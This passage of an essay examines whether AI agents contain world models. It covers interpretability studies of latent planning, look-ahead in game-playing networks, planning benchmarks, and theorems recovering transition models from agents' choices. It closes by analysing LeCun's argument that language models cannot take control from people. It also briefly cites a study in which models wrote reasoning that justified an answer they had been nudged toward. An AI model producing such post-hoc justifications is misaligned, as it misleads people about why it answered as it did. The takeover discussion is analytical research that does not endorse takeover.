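| Reward for completing tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Prediction reward, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Learning to predict results helped the models act, and the format-only control shows that they had learned more than how to format commands. In ALFWorld, the gain was modest compared with the gain from directly rewarding success, but combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. On τ²-Bench, the benefit depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest of the three models tested there, had trouble using what it learned about the environment to make better decisions.

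In ALFWorld, training on the exact text of the next state had the opposite effect and made the agent almost useless. This was partly because the training damaged the model's other abilities, as shown by a 10-point drop in its score on a test of general knowledge. In *From Word to World*, the same kind of training produced an excellent simulator, but a separate model chose the actions.

The reason the successful training worked is less clear. The model might have begun to imagine the result of each action before choosing it, or it might have learned which actions are pointless. In ALFWorld, the share of invalid or inefficient actions fell from 59 to 39 percent, and in τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls fell from 25 to 9 percent. A model that has often had to predict an error message could learn to avoid the command that causes it without imagining the result each time.

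## Planning inside and outside the network

Researchers use the word "planning" for several abilities. A model may hold a goal in its activations, such as the word that will end a line of verse. It may choose earlier words that lead up to that goal. Or it may predict where several possible actions would lead and compare the results to choose between them. Only this last ability needs a transition model. In the corridor, a policy of always stepping toward the goal's square keeps track of a goal and takes steps that fit it, but never predicts where a step leads.

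Latent planning is planning that a model does in its activations without writing it down. Most of the evidence on latent planning in language models concerns goals and the steps that fit them. The best evidence of networks comparing options comes from those that play games.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features (directions in its activations) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance, rather than looking for one only when it reached the end of the line.

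The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break. The model now wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", as *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The edit changed the middle of the line as well as its last word, because "like a starving" no longer suited the ending. When Lindsey and colleagues added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the added word 70 percent of the time, even though the word had nothing to do with the poem.

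"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for a planned word in only about half of the poems examined, though the method may have missed some. The experiments also do not show that the model compared the two active words, "rabbit" and "habit", by working out what line each would lead to. Both words rhyme with "grab it", which may be enough to activate them, and the model may simply have used the more strongly active one.

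### How "accountant" leads to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) turned these observations into a definition in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A model engages in latent planning if it represents a future word and that representation causes the model both to produce the word later (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that suit it (backward planning).

They require a model's representation of a future word to cause the model to write it, because a probe can predict future words even if there is no planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can easily predict the number five places ahead. Backward planning, in which the represented word also shapes the words before it, is the harder condition to meet. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". But it would have written "is" in between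 anyway, so this example doesn't show backward planning.

Their simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". They gave Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", and the model has to choose the article before it writes the noun. In the largest model, this works roughly as follows:

1. The description activates features for accountants.
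2. These activate features that make "accountant" more likely as a word to write.
3. Those in turn activate features that favor "an" over "a".
4. The model writes "an", and then "accountant".

Only the largest model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the sentences that needed it. The two smallest always chose "a", the more common article. When Hanna and Ameisen set the features for the planned word to zero, the models did worse on sentences that needed "an". When they multiplied those features by five in sentences the models had gotten wrong, the models, including those with 4 and 8 billion weights, did much better. Neither edit made much difference where "a" was right, presumably because the models default to "a". Boosting random features did not help.

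Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the direction for "accountant" makes "an" more likely by itself by repeating the edits while holding all the other features fixed. The effects were much weaker, so the "accountant" features must work largely through the features for articles. They got similar results with "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose "is" because the answer will be 1. Since "is 1 dog" is hardly a fixed phrase, this makes it less likely that the model was just treating "an accountant" as a single unit. The smaller models could work out the number but still wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

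This is planning, but only one or two words ahead. In *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers behind the Claude study describes a similar case, "An astronomer", as planning on a very small scale. Such planning doesn't require a transition model either, since a learned link between certain nouns and "an" is enough.

### Planning and improvisation in other models

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when the same Qwen-3 models completed couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60 percent of the time, but it usually wrote most of the line before working on the rhyme. Near the end, features indicating that the line was almost over caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line.

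They then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for a different sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original and edited second lines, and had the model complete both while they steered it toward the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier words in the edited line had not made that rhyme more likely than those in the original. They found signs that the larger models prepare short phrases, such as "in the night", but planning over a whole line was rare.

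Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. Its next line was "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" affected the choice of that word but none of the words before it, so the model seems to have improvised.

The same model did plan in some of the short computer programs it wrote. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item. The program needs the name of the list, then a comma, then a rule containing the number 1, which stands for the second item because Python counts from zero. A feature for "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. In other places, sometimes only a word away,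 the model improvised rather than planned.

By contrast, Maar and colleagues concluded that all 23 models they tested plan, including some from the Gemma 2 family. The models had 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered each model toward a new rhyme by adding the average difference between its activations for lines with the new sound and lines with the original one. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. For example, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering, and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered toward "-ight". In another test, they gave the model second lines written without steering, but left out the first line and the last word. When the model filled in the missing word, it chose the original rhyme more often than expected by chance.

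Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a goal. Nainani and colleagues look for a specific future word, whereas Maar and colleagues accept a rhyming sound. A model that represents "rhymes with -ight" but not yet the word "light" would pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail Nainani and colleagues'. The fill-in test also has a weakness, because lines that rhyme with "night" are often about the night, and that subject alone could suggest "light".

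Where the researchers intervene also matters. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced activations at one position with those from a couplet that had a different rhyme. They did this at the last word of the first line and at the line break, in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. But only in Gemma-3-27B did replacing the activations there have much effect, producing the new rhyme 63 percent of the time at the best layer. Five attention heads, which copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break, accounted for most of this effect. (Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough.)

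The other models kept attending to the last word of the first line as they wrote. Maar and colleagues edited whichever position worked best for each model, and according to Ma and Rui, this was the last word in most models. Editing a word that the model later attends to is much like changing the prompt, so the new ending is weak evidence that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance.

All these open models are small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen also suspect that training on next-token prediction does little to encourage planning. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", and the model predicts the next word from that. Training a model on text it has written would make it continue from its own mistakes, which might encourage more planning.

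### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

The evidence is stronger in games. Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally uses the network to guide a separate search program, but they ran the network without it, so the network had to choose its move in a single pass. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve and a weaker version could not.

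In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the first move. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations for the square of the later move with those from a slightly altered board. On average, this reduced the odds of the right first move by as much as a drop in probability from 50 to 13 percent would. Replacing the activations for most other squares had far less effect. They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. A probe could read the player's second move from the network's activations 92 percent of the time.

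These tests followed only the best line of play, so they show that the network looks ahead but not that it compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested the same network on 609 puzzles with an alternative line. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves.

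The network does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead still worked in these positions, but the later layers increasingly favored safe moves, and 87 percent of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues edited the activations to counter this preference, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

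Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, provides a more complete case. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how each move changes the puzzle. They count an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

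For each square of the maze, their probe read which way the agent would next push a box off it. These readings formed routes from boxes to targets. Sometimes the agent began with a direct route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made it wait five turns before moving, its routes became more accurate. They also edited the routes in mazes that had a short way and a long way around. The agent took the long way 90 to 99 percent of the time when they edited its own path, and 56 to 81 percent when they edited the path of a box.

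Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a similar network plans in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some of the network's weights extend a route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. These weights encode how each move changes a position, so Taufeeque and colleagues call them part of a learned transition model. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route replace it. This process resembles the search that found RRRR in the corridor, but the network extends many routes at once.

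Neither of these networks is a language model. Each learned one game with fixed rules, where looking ahead often decides the outcome. The Sokoban network also runs its layers several times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move, so it can keep improving a route.

### How far a language model can search in one pass

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, designed a task in which a language model must find a path without writing down any steps. Several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The prompt lists the links between points in scrambled order and names the point at the end of one branch. The model has to answer with the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike from the center, so the model can only beat guessing by tracing the links.

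A small transformer trained from scratch learned to trace three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training on the task. Xu and colleagues could only test GPT-5.4 with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off, and it reached seven. These figures are generous, because a depth counts if the model does detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

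Models trained on five-step problems could sometimes solve problems of up to eight steps, but models trained on six or more steps never did better than chance. So the main difficulty seems to be discovering the method during training, when models are scored only on their final answers. The small transformer's attention suggests that it works backward from the target. Working backward uses the links as a transition model in reverse, but the transformer doesn't need to compare branches, because only one path leads back from the target.

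When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the backward path, the models solved twenty-step problems after only 20 training updates. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found a similar dependence on written reasoning. In multi-step tasks, a model's activations reliably captured the final answer only in the last one or two steps of that reasoning.

### Plans written out in text

LeCun doesn't think that writing out the reasoning solves the problem. In *AI for the Real World*, a 2026 interview published by anneliesgamble, whose firm has invested in LeCun's company, he says that reasoning is a search through a model of the world and that language models have no such model. He calls written reasoning a "very, very inefficient" way of getting a next-token predictor to approximate that search. He makes an exception for mathematics and coding, where much of the reasoning consists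 of manipulating symbols.

But a model that writes out a plan and checks it is still planning. Suppose it writes down a possible action and the state it predicts will follow, finds that this leads to a dead end, and tries another action. It is comparing predicted results, using the text as memory. Planning can rely on a search outside the network, as it does in V-JEPA 2, the robot system that LeCun helped build.

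Recent results also make it hard to argue that language models can't plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems of eight types, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The models could reason in writing but could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. A second version of the problems had random strings in place of all meaningful names. The table shows how many problems each system solved. Scorpion Maidu and LAMA are conventional planning programs, which don't use the meanings of names.

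| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps. Even with random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the eight types of problem from their structure, so it may have remembered methods for those. But on the four types it never recognized, it did almost as well as it had before the names were randomized. LeCun is right about the inefficiency, though. The planning programs ran on a single processor core, while the language models needed large clusters of specialized chips.

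A valid plan does not prove that the model compared alternatives. In the block problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used a well-known recipe, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required tower. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on problems where a slightly better recipe gives the shortest plan. If each tower contains at most one of the blocks needed for the goal, one can simply uncover each of these blocks and stack them in order. The number of actions is

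C = 2 × (total number of blocks covering the needed blocks) + 2 × (number of needed blocks − 1)

With two needed blocks, one under three others and one under none, that is 6 + 2 = 8 actions. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with over 100 needed blocks, while conventional planners began to fail at about 25. But somebody who knows the recipe hardly has to search for these plans. When Bohnet and colleagues put two needed blocks in each tower, the recipe no longer worked so well. The model still solved about 58 percent of the problems, but the share it solved with the shortest plan fell from 21 to 10 percent.

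Written reasoning may also help with some parts of planning more than others. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion weights on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Larger models and those that reasoned in writing were better at judging which actions were possible and what each would change, but only slightly better at judging which situations could ever be reached. Spatial planning is still difficult for much stronger models. In *MindTopo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8 percent on planning tasks. On the easy ones it scored about 82 percent, while people scored nearly 100.

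A model can also leave the search to another program. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), language models translate a problem into PDDL, a formal language that specifies what each action requires and changes, and a conventional planner then searches for a plan. The PDDL description is a transition model. With this setup, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of four test sets and over 90 percent in the fourth. GPT-5-mini's average rose from 77 to 92 percent. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 percent with or without it, so stronger models may not always need the planner.

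A more serious objection to written plans is that the text may not determine the answer. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and others, in which models nudged toward a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. As with the rhyming couplet, the model selects the ending first and then writes steps that lead to it. But this can happen only when the model can reach the answer without the written steps. If the limit of seven or eight unwritten steps holds more widely, a model that produces a valid 200-step plan must be relying on what it writes.

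## Proofs that capable agents must contain a predictive model

It is hard to explain how a 200-step plan could work unless something in the agent's activations or written reasoning predicted what the steps would do. Some researchers have tried to turn this intuition into a theorem. With such a theorem, one could infer from an agent's success alone that it has a transition model, without probing its network or asking it for predictions.

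In a famous 1970 paper, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby called this fixed response a model, so even a regulator that did the same thing in every state would qualify. Richens and colleagues set out to prove a result that excludes such trivial cases.

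### What the theorem assumes

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The transition probabilities never change, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The corridor of five squares fits this description if a move into a wall leaves the piece where it is. Suppose that other moves also sometimes fail and leave the piece where it is.

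A simple goal is either to take a certain action or to reach a certain state, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be chained so that the agent must achieve them in order, and the depth n is the number of simple goals in the chain. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair often fails, the robot does better to look for the engineer, so its choice is evidence about the odds of success.

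The agent is a policy that takes the history and the goal and returns an action. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If the best agent would succeed 80 percent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it was trained. They prove that its choices determine an approximate transition model, with an estimate of p(s′ | s, a) for every state, action and outcome.

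### One query in the corridor

Suppose that R works 70 percent of the time from square 2, and that we want to find this out from the agent's choices. The piece is on square 3. We pick a number k and give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- Play R now, and then have at most k successes in five attempts at R from square 2.
- Play L now, and then have more than k successes in those five attempts.

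The agent can't influence how many attempts succeed. It can always return to square 2 for the next attempt, because there is no time limit. So the only difficult decision is the first move, which is a bet on how often R works.

| k | Chance of at most k successes (play R) | Chance of more than k (play L) | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | L |
| 1 | 3.1% | 96.9% | L |
| 2 | 16.3% | 83.7% | L |
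| 3 | 47.2% | 52.8% | L |
| 4 | 83.2% | 16.8% | R |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | R |

The best agent switches from L to R at k = 4. Taking the midpoint between 3 and 4 gives 3.5 successes out of 5, or an estimate of 0.7. This is exactly right only by luck, because any success rate between about 0.69 and 0.87 leads to a switch at the same place. More attempts narrow the range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole transition model, and we only need to see the agent's first move each time.

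An agent with δ = 0.1 would also have to switch at k = 4. Its closest decision is at k = 3, where the worse bet has 89 percent of the better bet's chance of success. This is just under the 90 percent that δ = 0.1 requires, so the agent must still play L. With δ = 0.2 it could play R there, and we would estimate 0.5.

### How accurate the recovered model is

If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

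|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Each attempt adds two links to the chain, one for getting to square 2 and playing R and one for landing where the goal requires. The opening move adds one more, so m attempts make a goal of depth n = 2m + 1, and the bound becomes √[P(1 − P) / (m(1 − δ))]. For a perfect agent, with δ = 0, this is the standard deviation of the success rate in m attempts. So we can estimate P from the agent's bets about as accurately as by trying the move m times and counting the successes.

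If δ is 0.1 and P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 (five attempts) and 0.07 for goals of depth 101 (50 attempts). Longer goals can make up for frequent failure, since an agent with δ = 0.9 has the same 0.07 limit at depth 901.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.05, the error at depth 101 is at most 0.03, which is over half of P. If P is 0.001, the maximum error is nearly five times P. An event that rare will probably not happen in 50 attempts, so even a perfect agent would bet as if it were impossible. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard without learning, for example, that a bridge collapses once in a thousand crossings.

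Some agents need no such model. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at every goal it must achieve with its next move, and they prove that its choices put no limits on any transition probability. All the actions might have the same effects, in which case every policy would be perfect, so any set of choices is compatible with any probability. In the corridor, such an agent still has to know that R is the better way to get from square 2 to square 3, but it doesn't need to know whether R works 70 percent of the time or 7 percent.

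### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents given between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the method still worked. For the agents with the most experience, the average error was 0.066 using goals of depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 at depth 600. The last figure is about the error expected from counting the outcomes of 10,000 random steps, so most of it probably came from gaps in the agents' experience, not from the method. For the agents with only 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155.

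However, Richens and colleagues had built each agent with an explicit transition model, which it used to choose its actions. The experiment shows that the queries can recover this built-in model, but it could not show that an agent built without a model acquires one.

### Agents that act at random or can't see the state

The original proof covers only agents that see the full state of their environment and always make the same choice in the same situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. This brings the theorem closer to covering language models, which usually choose their words partly at random and rarely see everything that matters.

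Randomness makes the guarantee weaker. Suppose an agent chooses between L and R by flipping a fair coin. It wins half of its bets whatever the environment is like, and the best agent can't win more than all of them, so the coin-flipper meets the standard for δ = 0.5 without knowing anything. Cifuentes therefore assumes that δ is below 0.5 and gets this bound for m attempts:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P)C / m] + 2C/(3m) + 1/m

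where C = log[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)]. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 attempts, the limit is 0.12 instead of 0.07. As δ approaches 0.5, C grows without limit and the guarantee disappears.

Cifuentes proves that the theorem also holds for agents that can't see the state, as if the corridor were so dark that every square looked the same. Only the agent's first move, which is a bet, takes skill. After that it can wander at random, because it will eventually have played R on square 2 as often as the goal requires. It may achieve the goal without ever knowing that it has. But an agent that had always lived in the dark could not have learned how often R works from square 2. The theorem therefore describes what a successful agent must know, even though an agent may have no way to learn it.

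Cifuentes notes that this result depends on defining the goals in terms of the true squares. If the goals mention only what the agent can observe, a perfect agent in the dark needs no transition probabilities. The proof might also fail if the agent were penalized for slowness, since wandering at random takes a long time.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. With 50 attempts, the original goals list all of the more than 10¹⁵ possible orders of successes and failures. Each of Cifuentes's goals has just two alternatives, such as R working several times in a row or failing on the first try. If P is 0.7, a perfect agent chooses three successes in a row (34 percent) over a failure on the first try (30 percent), but chooses the failure over four successes in a row (24 percent). From these two choices alone, we can infer that P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

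### Good performance on average

Both proofs require the agent to do well on every goal in the set, but real agents fail at some goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent's average regret is low. Regret is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible, so δ was a limit on the regret for each goal.

Nayebi's proof uses the fact that a wrong bet costs little when the odds are nearly even and a lot when they are not. If w is the chance that the agent makes the wrong bet, and the better bet wins with probability ½ + g, then

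regret = w × 4g / (1 + 2g)

In the corridor, an agent that always bets wrong has a regret of about 11 percent at k = 3 and 80 percent at k = 2. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the lopsided bets right, and those bets are enough to give a rough estimate of the transition probabilities.

But averaging weakens the guarantee. In the original theorem, longer goals can make up for any δ below 1. In Nayebi's version, the upper limit on the average error never falls below the average regret, however long the goals are. This is a serious weakness in large environments, where most transitions are impossible. If there are 20 states, the probabilities of an action's 20 outcomes add up to 1, so guessing zero for all of them gives an average error of 0.05. An agent that always bet on "at most k" would have an average regret of about 5 percent or less while knowing nothing about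 the environment. So the theorem guarantees little unless the average regret is well below 1 divided by the number of states. Nayebi avoids this problem in the results on partial observation by assuming a mix of tests in which neither bet is nearly always right.

In those results, Nayebi states the goals in terms of observations, which also avoids the oddity of the dark corridor. The agent bets on whether a series of actions will lead to a particular observation. A single bet at even odds shows only whether the probability is above or below one half, so it can't distinguish 60 percent from 90. To find the probability itself, we let the agent choose between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance. The agent should switch to the lottery when the lottery's chance of winning passes the probability of the observation.

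Nayebi also proves that an agent will do badly if its memory treats two histories alike when they call for opposite, confident bets. This resembles Vafa and colleagues' distinction test, except that failing here provably worsens the agent's performance. The proof applies only to differences that affect the bets in the evaluation. If no goal depends on the color of the corridor's walls, an agent can perform perfectly without representing their color.

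Even a complete transition model leaves some questions about cause and effect unanswered. Suppose R has just failed in a gust of wind. Would L have worked at that same moment? The transition probabilities give how often each move works, but we can't tell from them whether the gust that stopped R would also have stopped L. Nayebi shows that in general one can't recover the answer from the agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect.

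### A recoverable model need not be one the agent consults

A program could store the answers to the six corridor bets as the string LLLLRR, which somebody else would have had to work out. It would always make the right opening move, and we could recover the estimate of 0.7 from its choices, even though the program never uses that number or any other probability.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. Their standard for a world model is therefore looser in one respect than that of Li and colleagues, who did not count a stored table of moves as one.

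One could reply that no table would be big enough for every goal. By Cifuentes's count, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so an agent of limited size that succeeded at all of them would have to reuse information from one goal to the next. A transition model is a compact way to do that. This argument is plausible, but it is separate from the proofs, which use far fewer goals, only a handful for each transition in the corridor. A table or a collection of heuristics might cover those.

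To find out whether a network uses a transition model, researchers have to intervene on it. Suppose they edit its activations so that it bets as if R worked only 30 percent of the time from square 2. If the network uses a single estimate, its other bets on that move should shift to match, and it should start avoiding routes that depend on the move. If it uses a table of separate answers, the edit may change only one of them. Richens and colleagues' method can't distinguish these cases because it uses only the agent's choices, but for the same reason it works on agents whose activations nobody can inspect.

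### Brooks's objection

Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that every route to general agents requires learning a model. They present the theorem as an answer to Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model. On this view, an intelligent agent can keep looking at its surroundings and reacting to them instead of predicting them.

Whether they are right depends on the kind of goal. In the corridor where moves sometimes fail, the earlier policy "R if the goal has a higher number than the current square, L if it has a lower one" will eventually visit squares 5, 1, 4 and 2 in that order, because it can always repeat a failed move. It achieves every goal of this kind, however long the sequence, and makes the same choices whether R works 70 percent of the time or 7 percent. So long goals do not by themselves force an agent to have a transition model. The goals in the proofs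 do so because the agent has to commit to a choice before it sees how its attempts turn out, and can't change that choice later.

Some real tasks are like that. In the online shop from the earlier experiments, a wrong purchase ends the task, so an agent can't test the checkout first. Brooks's approach fails there unless the agent has a rule that happens to pick the right product. The theorem rules out his approach for an agent that must do nearly as well as possible at every goal, including irreversible bets, but leaves it possible for an agent whose tasks mostly let it look and try again.

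### Do language models meet the assumptions?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can finish. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR's statistical model predicts it will succeed half the time. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR published new results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). By then, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

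METR's 50 percent success rate doesn't give δ = 0.5, because it is an average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the other half also scores 50 percent, but its δ is 1. If δ were 0.5 on every task, the bound with n = 101 would put the error for P = 0.5 at no more than 0.1, and a week of programming surely involves more than 101 steps. But at that δ, an agent that acts partly at random would be exactly at the point where Cifuentes's guarantee disappears. METR's 80 percent horizon would be a better fit, but it is shorter, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is not closing as models improve.

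METR's figures therefore don't establish what the theorems assume, though the agents may still have a transition model. Their success is still impressive, because finishing half of a set of week-long programming tasks is far harder than winning half of a set of either-or bets, which random guessing would achieve on average.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect substitute for the depth of a goal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling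 time changed by less than 10 percent. Reviewers also rejected at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, according to Metavert.

More basically, the theorems require success at many goals in one environment, while METR's tasks mostly test different situations. The research group Epoch AI ran a test closer to what the theorems need, using real tasks from its own workplace. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent could fall short of that standard and still do well enough for the theorems to apply, so this result doesn't settle the question either.

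Programming also suits Brooks's approach unusually well, because an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, usually without lasting harm. Models do worse at work that nobody can check quickly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. We would expect this pattern if agents depended heavily on trying things out, but a simpler explanation is that developers can train models more easily on tasks with automatic checks.

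If a language-model agent did meet the assumptions, its transition model might still not be in the network. The policy in these theorems includes everything between receiving the goal and taking the action, which for an AI agent can include writing pages of reasoning and running programs. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without written reasoning, on 43 sets of questions. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50 percent horizon of roughly three minutes. The tasks differ from METR's, so the two horizons aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that most of an agent's success on long tasks probably depends on what it writes and runs. An agent could write a small simulator of the corridor, use it to choose its bets, and then delete it. We could then recover a transition model from its choices even if its activations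 had never contained one.

Nayebi suggests trying the lottery method on the most capable agents. It would measure the predictions implied by an agent's choices, which may differ from the answers it gives when a benchmark tests it on predicting the next state. If an agent's bets were badly wrong in some environment, the agent could not be reliable at every goal there. This is a precise version of LeCun's claim that an agent without a transition model can't be generally competent. But if language-model agents became reliable at every kind of goal in some environment, including bets they couldn't take back, LeCun could no longer maintain that their policies contain no transition model of it.

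## Which sense of "world model" the danger argument needs

LeCun's claim that language models have no transition model is also one of his reasons for thinking they won't take over the world. As TechSpot reports, he told *The Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." and that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. In a public interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), the journalist Nicholas Thompson asked LeCun whether his optimism came partly from believing that such models will never become all-powerful, and LeCun said that it did.

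### The argument that language models can't take control

LeCun's statements on various occasions add up to roughly this argument:

1. To take control away from people, a system would have to plan.
2. To plan, it would have to predict the results of its actions.
3. Language models cannot predict the results of their actions.
4. Therefore, language models cannot take control away from people.

He has explicitly stated the second and third premises. He told anneliesgamble that a system has to predict the consequences of its actions to act intelligently, and that language models are "completely incapable" of this. He was more cautious at Brown University, which quotes him as saying that "almost none" of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions.

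The first premise is mostly implicit. It is plausible for a takeover that people resist, but people could also lose control without any AI planning for it. LeCun told Thompson that the biggest danger, at least in the short term, is that assistants from a handful of companies will filter everything people see online. The argument above doesn't cover that danger.

The premises also use "planning" in two senses. If planning means searching through predicted results, the second premise is true by definition, but the first is doubtful, because the corridor policy of always stepping toward the goal's square reaches the goal without a search. If planning means taking any series of steps toward a goal, the first premise is hard to deny, but the corridor policy is a counterexample to the second. The argument therefore also needs the claim that nobody could take control of the world by following a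 simple policy like this one.

The third premise is false as stated, since language models predict the results of many actions, though more accurately for some than for others. A weaker version is that they predict too badly to take control. This may be true, but to assess it we need to know which actions matter and how accurate the predictions would have to be.

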